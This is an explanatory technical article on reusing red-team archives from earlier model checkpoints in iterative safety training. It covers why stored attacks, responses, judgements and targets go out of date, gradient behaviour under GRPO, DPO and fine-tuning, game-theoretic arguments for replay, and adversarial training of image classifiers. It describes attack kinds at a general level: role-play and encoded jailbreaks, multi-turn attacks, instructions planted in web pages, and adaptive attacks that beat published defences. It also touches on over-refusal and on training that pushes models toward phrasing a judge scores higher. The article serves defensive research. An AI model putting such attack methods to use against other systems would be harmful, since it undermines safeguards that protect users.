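# Stale adversarial data from earlier model versions in iterative safety training

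## How safety training uses past failures, and what can go out of date

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or to answer them safely. Much of it uses past failures. People or programs attack the model, and the developer keeps the attacks that worked and trains the next version on them. This is usually called adversarial training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as creating attacks that try to elicit harmful behaviour and then training the model to resist them. It works imperfectly, because attackers keep finding new attacks that succeed against new models.

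Each round of training also changes the model, so after a few rounds the developer has a large collection of attacks, answers and verdicts that all come from earlier versions. How well the collection still matches the current model's weaknesses depends partly on what it contains and which parts the developer still uses.

### One round of training

A round of safety training starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. Red-teamers send it prompts meant to make it misbehave. The developer logs each exchange, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the response broke the rules. For each failure, somebody writes a better response, or the developer samples several from a model and picks a good one. The developer then trains the checkpoint on the attack prompts paired with the better responses. If the resulting model passes its tests, it becomes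 the next checkpoint, and the red-teamers start again.

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this loop by hand in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, using a classifier that sorted messages into offensive and safe. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. The researchers then retrained it on the messages from every round so far, and the workers tried to fool the retrained classifier.

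Four years later, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) automated the loop at Meta in *MART*. One language model wrote attack prompts and a second, the target, answered them. Two scoring models rated each answer for safety and helpfulness. Prompts whose answers fell below a safety threshold went back to the attacking model as examples of what to write next. Answers that cleared both thresholds became training data for the target. Because the target produced few good answers in the first round, Ge and colleagues put a safety instruction in front of the prompts and collected the better answers that resulted.

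*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of this approach. Several red-teaming methods attack the current model, and the system keeps only the attack–response pairs that count as unsafe. An automated search then tries different proportions of three kinds of training data: examples built from the new attacks, examples from earlier safety training (reusing these is called replay), and general tasks such as mathematics problems, which protect the model's ordinary abilities. A new checkpoint replaces the current one only if it is safer and has not become too much worse in other respects, including over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues repeat the procedure for every checkpoint because, they say, the safety of one does not necessarily carry over to its successors.

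What piles up over the rounds is a red-team archive: the stored attacks, transcripts and judgements from earlier checkpoints.

### From records to training data

The simplest way to use a record is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce a target response to a given prompt. Other methods use preference pairs, meaning two responses to one prompt with a judgement of which is better. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the standard account of two of these methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on the pairs to score any response, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

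These methods use different parts of the archive. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's account of its automated red-teamer, that supervised fine-tuning needs complete demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning takes a malicious prompt and rewards the model for handling it well. OpenAI uses the attacks it generates for its production models as prompts for reinforcement learning. So a developer could in principle discard every old answer in the archive and still get some use out of the old prompts.

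Responses are on-policy if the developer samples them from the model now in training, and off-policy otherwise, even if they come from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a looser definition that also counts pairs from "a recent checkpoint" as on-policy. The stricter definition is more helpful for thinking about old data because the looser one hides the differences between checkpoints. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the pairs in standard DPO often come from an older checkpoint or a different family of models, and the model's own text comes to look nothing like them as training proceeds.

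A related distinction is between offline training, which uses a dataset fixed beforehand, and online training, which keeps gathering new data as the model changes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) vary how many training updates pass before the copy of the model that generates responses is updated to match the copy being trained. Training is offline if this never happens and fully online if it happens after every update. With DPO on mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.7% on the Math500 test with offline training and 58.9% when the copies were matched every 100 updates, which was about as good as fully online training.

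Slightly old responses therefore seem to do little harm, at least in mathematics. But a hundred updates is a very small gap compared with the one between two released versions of a model, so the result is little evidence of how a year-old archive would affect training.

### What is in a record, and how each part ages

The following invented record has four parts: an attack prompt, a model response, a judgement and a target response. In the prompt, a user asks checkpoint 1 to play a retired car thief telling his nephew about the old trade. The model responds with a general account of how car thieves work. A reviewer judges the response unsafe, and a contractor writes a one-line refusal as the target response.

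The text of the attack prompt stays the same, but it may no longer work, because later training may have taught the model to recognize this kind of role-play as an attack. Stored conversations go out of date more easily than single prompts. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that later turns depend on earlier ones, so an attacker's third message was a reply to something checkpoint 1 had just said, and checkpoint 2 may say something else. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) separates static dialogue evaluation, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive tasks, where the model's choices affect what it sees next. Replaying a stored conversation is a form of static evaluation. If the replayed attack fails, the model may have become more robust, or the script may no longer fit the conversation.

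The model response goes out of date first, becoming off-policy as soon as training changes the model. It is still an accurate record of what checkpoint 1 wrote, but it has fewer uses as training data, since pushing checkpoint 2 away from a sentence it would no longer write may teach it very little.

The reviewer's judgement depends on the rules in force at the time, and OpenAI has changed such rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in the company's policy on illicit wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model should refuse if the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the newer policy, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, the decision depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. In one of the paper's examples, the model may now answer a question about the most effective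 strategies of car thieves with a broad overview of commonly known methods. The general account in the invented record would probably pass under the newer policy, and the verdict "unsafe" would be wrong.

An automated judge that worked well on one model's answers may do worse on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 responses. On plain harmful requests, one widely used judge was right about 45% of the time for a Llama model and up to 58% of the time for a Gemma model, where guessing would score 50%. These scores are lower than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers labelled only responses that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, which are mostly hard cases. The models also came from different families, and two neighbouring checkpoints of one model presumably differ less. Still, a developer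 who keeps an old judge for a new checkpoint has reason to retest it.

The target response can fail in two separate ways, and Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, have a name for each. Specification staleness arises when the developer changes its guidelines, so that the stored target teaches a policy it has dropped. The contractor's one-line refusal is a case of this. Such changes are routine: OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update of August 18, 2026 to the Model Spec, the company's document on intended behaviour, which among other things removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models. Capability staleness arises when an older and weaker model wrote the target. The target may follow the current rules perfectly well and still be a worse answer than the new model would give on its own, in which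 case training on it can pull the new model down. (Irpan and colleagues tested this second idea and got mixed results.)

Both of those terms describe the responses in the archive. The attacks can also go out of date, when they no longer match what breaks the current model. "Attack staleness" is a convenient name for this, modeled on the other two terms, though Irpan and colleagues do not use it.

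A record can have any one of the three problems without the others. For example, the car-thief prompt may still draw an overly detailed answer from checkpoint 2, which makes it a live attack (a stored attack that still succeeds against the current model) with an obsolete target. Replacing old targets takes fairly little work. The developer can have the current model answer the undisguised request and use that answer, as Irpan and colleagues do. New targets don't fix attack staleness, which requires the developer to run the old attacks again and look for new ones.

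### Three questions about an old attack

A developer who asks whether its archive is "still good" could mean any of three things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence for another.

Staleness could mean that old attacks no longer work. The test is to run them against the current model and count how many succeed. The only real complication is chance, because models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. An attack that works one time in four may enter the archive after a single success, then fail about three reruns in four against the same checkpoint. Some apparent staleness is therefore due to chance, and rerunning the archive against the old checkpoint shows how much.

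Old attacks can also be out of date in the sense that training on them no longer helps. Rerunning them on the current model cannot settle this. An attack that no longer works may still be worth including in training, because without it the model could forget what it had learned, which is the reason for replay. Training on an attack that does still work may give the model only a narrow defense. Wallace and colleagues warn that collections of attacks are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. To find out whether the old attacks help, a developer has to train one model with them and one without, then compare the two on attacks from outside the archive.

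Doing well on an archive of past attacks seems to be weak evidence that the current model is safe. Archived attacks are static, meaning fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to the model it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these had originally been reported to have attack success rates (the share of attacks, or of attacked goals, that produce the unwanted behaviour) near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rates were above 90% for most of them. One of the 12 was Meta SecAlign, a model trained by its developers to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, while a search that adapted to the model succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting.

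Huang and colleagues similarly write that "the failure pattern has simply shifted" in newer models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 73 static cases, released in February 2024, that check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user wrongly objects. None of the cases made the model give way, but an attacker that learned from its replies succeeded in 46% of attempts.

Old tests do not always become less effective like this, though. On another of their tasks, which checks whether a model remembers a user's stated preferences, the three smallest models still failed 35% to 40% of the 20 static cases, a higher rate than the adaptive attacker achieved. Failures on archived attacks therefore point to a real problem in the current model, but passing them is only weak evidence of how it would handle anything else.

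### An archive of 1,000 attacks

In a hypothetical example, an archive holds 1,000 attacks that all succeeded against checkpoint 1. Most use role-play, some hide the request in encoded text, and a few are multi-turn conversations. The developer trains checkpoint 2 and runs all 1,000 attacks against it.

| Attack type | Number in archive | Checkpoint 2 fails on | Live attacks | Share of archive | Share of live attacks |
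|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 700 | 2% | 14 | 70% | 15% |
| Encoded text | 200 | 10% | 20 | 20% | 21% |
| Multi-turn | 100 | 60% | 60 | 10% | 64% |
| All | 1,000 | 9.4% | 94 | 100% | 100% |

If the developer now trains checkpoint 3 on random draws from the archive, about 91 of every 100 examples will be attacks that checkpoint 2 already resists. Seventy of the 100 will be role-play attacks, which are nearly solved. Only about six will be multi-turn attacks that still work, even though multi-turn conversation is by far the largest weakness the archive can reveal.

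Re-testing fixes this problem and takes only 1,000 queries plus the judging. The developer can give more weight to the 94 attacks that still work and keep some of the other 906 as replay data. But 94 examples are few to learn from, and 60 of them may be variations on a few tricks, so overfitting becomes a bigger worry.

The fall from 100% to 9.4% also overstates the improvement. Checkpoint 1 failed on every attack in the archive because the archive includes only attacks that succeeded against it. Suppose the red-teamers had tried another 5,000 attacks on checkpoint 1 without success and, like Zheng and colleagues' system, kept only the successful ones. Some of the 5,000 discarded attacks might work on checkpoint 2, but re-running the archive would not reveal this because it doesn't include them.

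The archive also lacks attacks on weaknesses that checkpoint 1 could not have had. Suppose checkpoint 2 can read web pages and follows instructions that a stranger has planted in one. Checkpoint 1 could not open web pages, so the archive has no record of such an attack.

Weak points seem to move between real versions, too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports on three Claude models under matched attacks. Opus 4.8 was weakest on operational and technical requests, and Fable 5 on informational ones. Fable 5.1, a point release, lost most of the robustness that Fable 5 had gained, and its weak points were in a third category. In the invented case, the developer could train checkpoint 3 until it resists all 1,000 stored attacks, and the planted web page might still work as well as before. To find that weakness, someone has to try attacks on the new model that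 are not in the archive.

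## Theory: when old attacks still teach a changed model

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training concerns attacks on the current model only. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out for image classifiers, where an attack is a small change to a picture. For a language model, an attack can be any disguise for a harmful request, and the objective becomes:

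minimize over θ: the average over requests of [ the maximum over attacks a of L(θ, a) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(θ, a) is the loss, which is high when the model responds badly to attack a. The attacker chooses a to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses θ to make that maximum as small as possible (the outer minimum). If the developer gets the whole expression close to zero, no attack in the permitted set works.

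The worst attack depends on θ, so the developer has to look for it again whenever the model changes. Training on an archive skips that search. After T rounds the archive holds attacks a₁ to a_T, where aₜ is the worst attack that the red-teamers found on round t's model, and the developer solves an easier problem:

minimize over θ: the average over t of L(θ, aₜ)

For any given request, no stored attack can do more damage to the current model than the worst possible attack on it. The archive loss is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing it to zero doesn't set an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

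Training on archived attacks can also move the model in the wrong direction. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the current worst attack gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. (Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in their experiments.) The theorem gives no such guarantee for an attack that used to be the worst. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) includes a case where the gradient at the wrong attack is zero, so training stops while the worst-case loss is still high.

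Training on fresh attacks isn't guaranteed to reduce the worst-case loss either. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which a training step using the gradient at a true worst attack raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. This can happen when two attacks are equally damaging, because a step that defends against one may make the other worse.

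### How much an already resisted attack contributes

Whether an old attack still changes the model depends a good deal on the training method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. In the version that *DAPO* (2025) describes, each response receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

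Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the gradient is zero too.

Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and the developer samples 8 responses that each fail independently with probability p. The group gives no gradient if all 8 fail or all 8 pass, which happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The developer could instead keep sampling until it has at least one pass and one failure. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average.

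| Chance that a response fails | Groups of 8 with no gradient | Average responses until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 100 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 10 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 100 |

In any single round of GRPO, the model thus learns most from attacks that work about half the time, whatever their age. An attack that works one time in a hundred is nearly useless. A brand-new jailbreak that works 99 times in a hundred is nearly useless too, because the model almost never produces a good answer for training to reinforce.

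This makes GRPO a crude filter for an archive. In the earlier example of 1,000 stored attacks, the failure rates were 2% for role-play, 10% for encoded text and 60% for multi-turn conversations. If each attack has the failure probability of its type, groups of 8 would give a gradient for about 104 of the 700 role-play prompts, 114 of the 200 encoded ones and 98 of the 100 conversations. Role-play would shrink from 70% of the archive to 33% of the useful prompts, and multi-turn would grow from 10% to 31%, without a separate round of re-testing. The developer would still have to generate and judge the other 680 or so groups of responses.

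*DAPO* addresses this by sampling extra prompts and dropping those where every response succeeds or every response fails. When the researchers added this step to their other improvements, the score on a mathematics contest rose from 42 to 50. In safety training, the dropped prompts include those that guard against forgetting. Dropping them does less harm than it seems to, because if the model begins to forget an old defence, failures reappear, the groups become mixed and the gradient returns. This only works if the developer leaves the prompt in the pool and keeps sampling it.

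All of this assumes pass/fail rewards, but some developers use graded ones. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1. Graded scores can differ even when every response is a sound refusal, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Eight sound refusals scored between 0.97 and 0.99 can therefore produce advantages as large as those from a group that contains real failures. An old attack then still changes the model, but mostly by pushing it towards phrasing the judge scores slightly higher.

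DPO has no groups, but it does have a weight that can fade. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss on a preference pair as −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and m is the margin:

m = β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ]

In this formula, y⁺ is the better response and y⁻ the worse one, π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), or −1/(1 + e^m). By the chain rule, the gradient on the pair is:

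−β × 1/(1 + e^m) × [ ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻) ]

The middle factor is the weight. It is 0.5 when m = 0, 0.12 when m = 2 and 0.007 when m = 5, so a pair that the model has learned to separate well has little further effect.

However, m measures change since the reference model, not how well the current model behaves. At the start of a round, a developer might well use the newest checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference. Then π equals π₀, m is zero for every pair, and a pair the model learned three rounds ago gets the same weight of 0.5 as a new one. Old pairs start with a low weight only if the developer keeps the old reference.

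Unlike GRPO, supervised fine-tuning keeps updating the model on attacks it already refuses reliably. Its loss on a record is −log π(y), where y is the stored target response, and this reaches zero only if the model gives that exact text with certainty. Suppose the current model refuses an old attack 999 times in 1,000, but spreads its refusals evenly over 20 wordings. With pass/fail rewards, 99.2% of GRPO groups on this prompt would give no gradient. Under supervised fine-tuning, the stored wording has a probability of about 5%, so the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and training keeps pushing the model towards that wording. These updates teach the model style rather than safety, and if the target is out of date, they also teach it old policy.

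Generating fresh targets with the current model, as Irpan and colleagues do, also fixes this. Once the model answers the disguised and undisguised requests the same way, the average gradient on that attack is zero. Supervised fine-tuning then behaves more like GRPO, and solved attacks mostly stop affecting training without being filtered out.

### Stored conversations and compounding mistakes

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, provides the standard analysis of tasks where a model's earlier steps affect what it encounters later. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that trains only on situations the expert encounters and errs in them with probability ε per step. When the learner acts on its own, it may make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. The bound grows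 with the square of T because one early mistake can lead the learner into situations it wasn't trained on, where it may err at every remaining step.

Their alternative, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to all the earlier data, and retrains on everything. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. For a task of 50 steps with ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the first bound is 25 mistakes and the second is 0.5, apart from a constant factor.

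The better bound requires that the expert can label any situation, the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), mistakes are recoverable so that u stays small, and the number of rounds grows roughly in line with uT. Even then, the guarantee is for the best model in the series, which may not be the last.

An archive of conversations from checkpoint 1 resembles the bad case, since checkpoint 2 will have conversations that the archive doesn't contain. But DAgger keeps all its data, so it supports keeping old data as much as collecting new data. This works because DAgger's expert never changes, but in safety training the "expert" is the developer's policy on good behaviour, which does change.

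Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between the two approaches is smaller than people had thought. They analyse plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. The shortfall grows only linearly with task length if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same parameters at every step (as language models do), and some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert. Online learning cannot do better without further assumptions. They still think online learning probably has benefits in practice that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

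This helps anyone with a large set of complete expert demonstrations. It helps less with a red-team archive, where an old checkpoint wrote the model's earlier turns and only the final reply has been corrected. A good model would not have ended up in the situations those turns lead to, and the current model may not either.

### Responses that nobody judged

Preference learning has a similar mismatch, because a stored pair of responses gives no information about a third that the old checkpoint never wrote. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this as coverage. A dataset covers a model if the model is never more than C times as likely to give a response as the source of the data was. When C is small, the data include plenty of what the model might write.

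Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the coverage bound C to hold for every model that training could produce (global coverage), while online RLHF needs it to hold only for models close to the reference (local coverage). Under either method, the shortfall from the best possible model is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the error of the learned rewards on the data. The local C is never larger than the global C and can be far smaller.

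A simplified version of Song and colleagues' counterexample has three possible responses to a prompt. The old checkpoint gave each of the first two half the time and never gave the third, so every stored pair compares the first with the second. Suppose the ideal model gives the three responses with probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0%. A model with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50% has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two judged responses, which is four to one in both cases. Half of that model's answers are ones nobody has judged, and in safety training they could be harmful. Song and colleagues show that some probability can shift to the third response even under the stricter assumption that DPO's implied rewards are almost exactly right on the data.

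Online RLHF avoids this by sampling from the model during training. If the third response appears in a sample, a penalty for diverging from the reference lowers its probability again. This keeps the model near the reference as long as the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping them.

"Online" here requires only that the responses being scored are new. The reward model still learns from a fixed set of old pairs. Under the theory, a developer can therefore keep using old judgements, provided that the current model hasn't moved too far from the checkpoint that produced them. But that distance can multiply over many rounds. If each round makes some response up to 10 times as likely as before, five rounds can make it 100,000 times as likely, and a bound with C = 100,000 is useless in practice.

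Song and colleagues' hybrid method is a compromise that needs no labels for new responses. It trains on the old pairs with DPO and uses fresh samples from the current model only to measure how far that model has moved from the reference model. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid won 50.5% of comparisons, against 44.4% for plain DPO, and stayed closer to the reference model.

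These results don't directly concern old attacks. Song and colleagues hold the distribution of prompts fixed, so their guarantees cover new responses to familiar prompts. If users start sending a kind of attack that the training prompts lack, neither theorem applies. The theory also doesn't imply that a model's own responses are always the best training data. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Zephyr, one of the models they tested, gained more at first from an existing dataset of other models' responses.

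### Why keep attacks that no longer work

The case for old attacks has been rather weak so far, because testing with them underestimates the risk, they often give no gradient, and they may teach outdated answers. The reason to keep them is that a model trained only on the newest attacks can repeatedly lose and relearn the same defenses.

Suppose a game has two attacks, A and B, and a defender with only enough capacity to block one of them completely. The defender can also split its capacity, blocking A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. In each round, the attacker uses whichever attack is more likely to work against the current defender.

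A defender that trains only on the latest attack can lose every round. When it blocks attack A, the attacker switches to B, and retraining to block B makes it vulnerable to A again. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee et al., 2022) proves that something similar happens to a simple linear classifier when some features are so weak that the attacker can reverse their apparent meaning. If the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight in one round, the attacker reverses the feature, and retraining leaves the weight zero or negative in the next round. Under certain conditions the weights never settle, even though ignoring those features altogether would be a stable and robust solution.

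Now let the defender keep every past attack and divide its capacity in the archive's proportions. The archive starts with a single A.

| Round | Archive (A, B) | Capacity on A, B | Attack used | Chance it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 100%, 0% | B | 100% |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% | A | 50% |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 67%, 33% | B | 67% |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 50%, 50% | A | 50% |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 60%, 40% | B | 60% |
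| 6 | 3, 3 | 50%, 50% | A | 50% |
| 7 | 4, 3 | 57%, 43% | B | 57% |

By round 99 the attacker succeeds 50.5% of the time, and the rate approaches 50%, the lowest any defender can guarantee in this game. The old attacks produce this improvement, including those the defender already blocks fairly well. The proportions in the archive also adjust to how much harm each attack does. If A did twice as much harm as B, the attacker would favour A until it made up two-thirds of the archive, at which point both attacks would do the same expected harm.

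Here, ordinary training would divide capacity in this way. If a fraction f of the archive is A, the average logarithmic loss is −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = f. Splitting capacity matters because if the defender put all of it into blocking the more common attack in its archive, the attacker could see which one that was, use the other, and still win every round.

The game is closely related to fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951 to solve two-player games. In each round, both players choose their best response to everything the opponent has done so far. Robinson proved in the same year that in a zero-sum game (one where each side gains what the other loses) the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. At equilibrium in the two-attack game, the attacker again wins half the time. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld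 and Wibisono (2026) note in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that fictitious play corresponds to Follow-the-Leader, an algorithm that always picks whatever would have done best on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues describe DAgger in the same terms, so two quite separate bodies of theory support training on all the data so far.

However, Robinson's result is weaker support for an archive than it first appears, because it concerns averages over the whole history, while users meet only the latest checkpoint. In fictitious play, each player chooses a single option in every round, so the latest defender may leave one attack completely open even when the average is nearly perfect. The attacker in fictitious play also responds to the defender's past average, whereas a real attacker can test the current model.

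Convergence can also be very slow. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) notes that Robinson's proof implies a rate. With two options per player, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. At that rate, halving the distance takes about four times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the same rate holds for games of any size, but Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with 10 options per player where it does not. Abernethy and colleagues have since shown that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. In one of their games, with 76 options per player, halving the distance takes about 256 times as many rounds. Mathematicians designed these games to converge slowly, and training against real attacks may converge much faster. Still, a developer who retrains a few dozen times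 can't rely on a result about the very long run.

Robinson's proof also requires the game to be zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a three-by-three non-zero-sum game, found by Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium. The penalty for over-refusal doesn't create this problem by itself, because it depends only on what the defender does and so doesn't change which attack is best for the attacker. But attackers and developers may well disagree about which harms matter most, in which case Robinson's guarantee doesn't apply.

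The argument for keeping old attacks also assumes that learning to block B makes the defender worse at blocking A, either because its capacity is limited or because it forgets. Otherwise, a defender trained on A and then on B would block both, and the stored copy of A would be redundant. Limited capacity constrains small networks. Mądry and colleagues found that some of their small networks, when trained against a strong attack, assigned every image to the same class, while larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. For large language models, forgetting seems the more likely reason to keep old attacks. In that case, the developer doesn't need to match the archive's proportions and only has to replay enough examples of A to maintain the defence against it.

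## Image classifiers trained on stored and freshly made attacks

Researchers first compared old and fresh attacks on image classifiers, where a program can attack every training picture any number of times. Most of the experiments use the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes).

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a change, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images by searching for the smallest change that would push a picture into a chosen wrong class. They also trained a small digit classifier on a stored pool of attacks, and kept replacing a random part of it with new attacks. The classifier's error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%,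 compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without the pool. They didn't report whether the network resisted attacks better, or whether the older attacks in the pool contributed anything.

### One-step and iterated attacks

That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation:

attacked image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

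Here x is the picture, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Each change is small, but hundreds of them add up. Because the attack needs only one gradient, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new attacks on the current network throughout training. With this training, the error rate under the attack on MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

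Attacks made on the original network fooled the one trained on attacks 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than fresh attacks did. Later work suggests that the fresh attacks had become weak, so this result may not mean that the old attacks had stayed effective.

Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step several times and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. For CIFAR10 they took seven steps from a random starting point, with an ε of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. To address the min–max problem in practice, they recomputed the attack against the current weights every time a picture came up in training. They then tested the finished network with seven-step attacks made on different networks.

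| Network used to make the attacks | Accuracy of the trained network |
|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 87.3% |
| A copy trained only on clean pictures | 86.0% |
| A separately trained copy of the defended network | 64.2% |
| The defended network itself | 50.0% |

Attacks made from the copy trained only on clean pictures are the closest match to an archive that a developer collects before any safety training. They lowered the defended network's accuracy by about one point, while fresh attacks lowered it by 37. Anyone who tested the network only with the old attacks would have concluded that the defense worked.

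### Training on attacks from fixed models

Iterated attacks took a lot of compute on ImageNet, so researchers trained on one-step attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained this way can get a low loss without becoming robust. The loss can curve so sharply around each picture that the network's gradient, which is used to compute the attacks, no longer points towards a damaging change.

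An Inception v3 network (a standard image classifier) trained on freshly made one-step attacks had an error rate of 26.6% against such attacks, but 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient. Attacks made on this network were also worse at fooling other networks. They gave an undefended Inception v4 network an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for attacks made on an undefended Inception v3. So the training data had got worse even though the attacks were new. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes other kinds of defence that also made gradient-based attacks fail without removing the weakness, and reports breaking seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year.

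Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to take some of the attacks from models that training could not affect. In each batch, they turned half the pictures into one-step attacks, made either on the current network or on one of several fixed, previously trained networks, chosen at random. Since the fixed networks never change, a developer can compute their gradients once and store them, which makes the method fairly similar to training on an archive.

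The table gives error rates for four versions of Inception v3. The last column shows the highest error rate over 20 attacks transferred from networks that were not used in training.

| Attacks used in training | Clean pictures | One-step attacks on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Own attacks only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Own attacks and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
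| Own attacks and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Training on attacks from fixed networks helped against other attacks of the same kind. Adding a third fixed network cut the worst error on transferred attacks by only 0.6 points. It also raised the error on the trained network's own one-step attacks by 13.3 points, because the share of fresh attacks in training had dropped from a third to a quarter. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from separating the attacks from the model being trained, and that the extra variety mattered much less.

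They also prove that a network that resists the fixed attackers used in training has bounded error against a future attacker, provided that the future attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the fixed ones. A developer with an archive usually can't check that condition, because it concerns attackers the developer hasn't seen yet.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, transferred attacks from a network trained on iterated attacks to Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception v3, whose accuracy dropped from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suspect that these attacks were stronger because of the network they came from, since Tramèr and colleagues had tested only with attacks from networks with weaker adversarial training or none. If so, an archive of attacks collected against a weak early checkpoint may prepare a model badly for attacks developed against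 a stronger one.

Attacks aimed directly at the ensemble-trained network did far more damage. Tramèr and colleagues found that it resisted iterated attacks no better than the network trained only on its own one-step attacks. Kannan and colleagues took the worst result from a set of direct attacks and found that the ensemble-trained network's accuracy was 1.3%, barely above the 0.7% of a network with no adversarial training.

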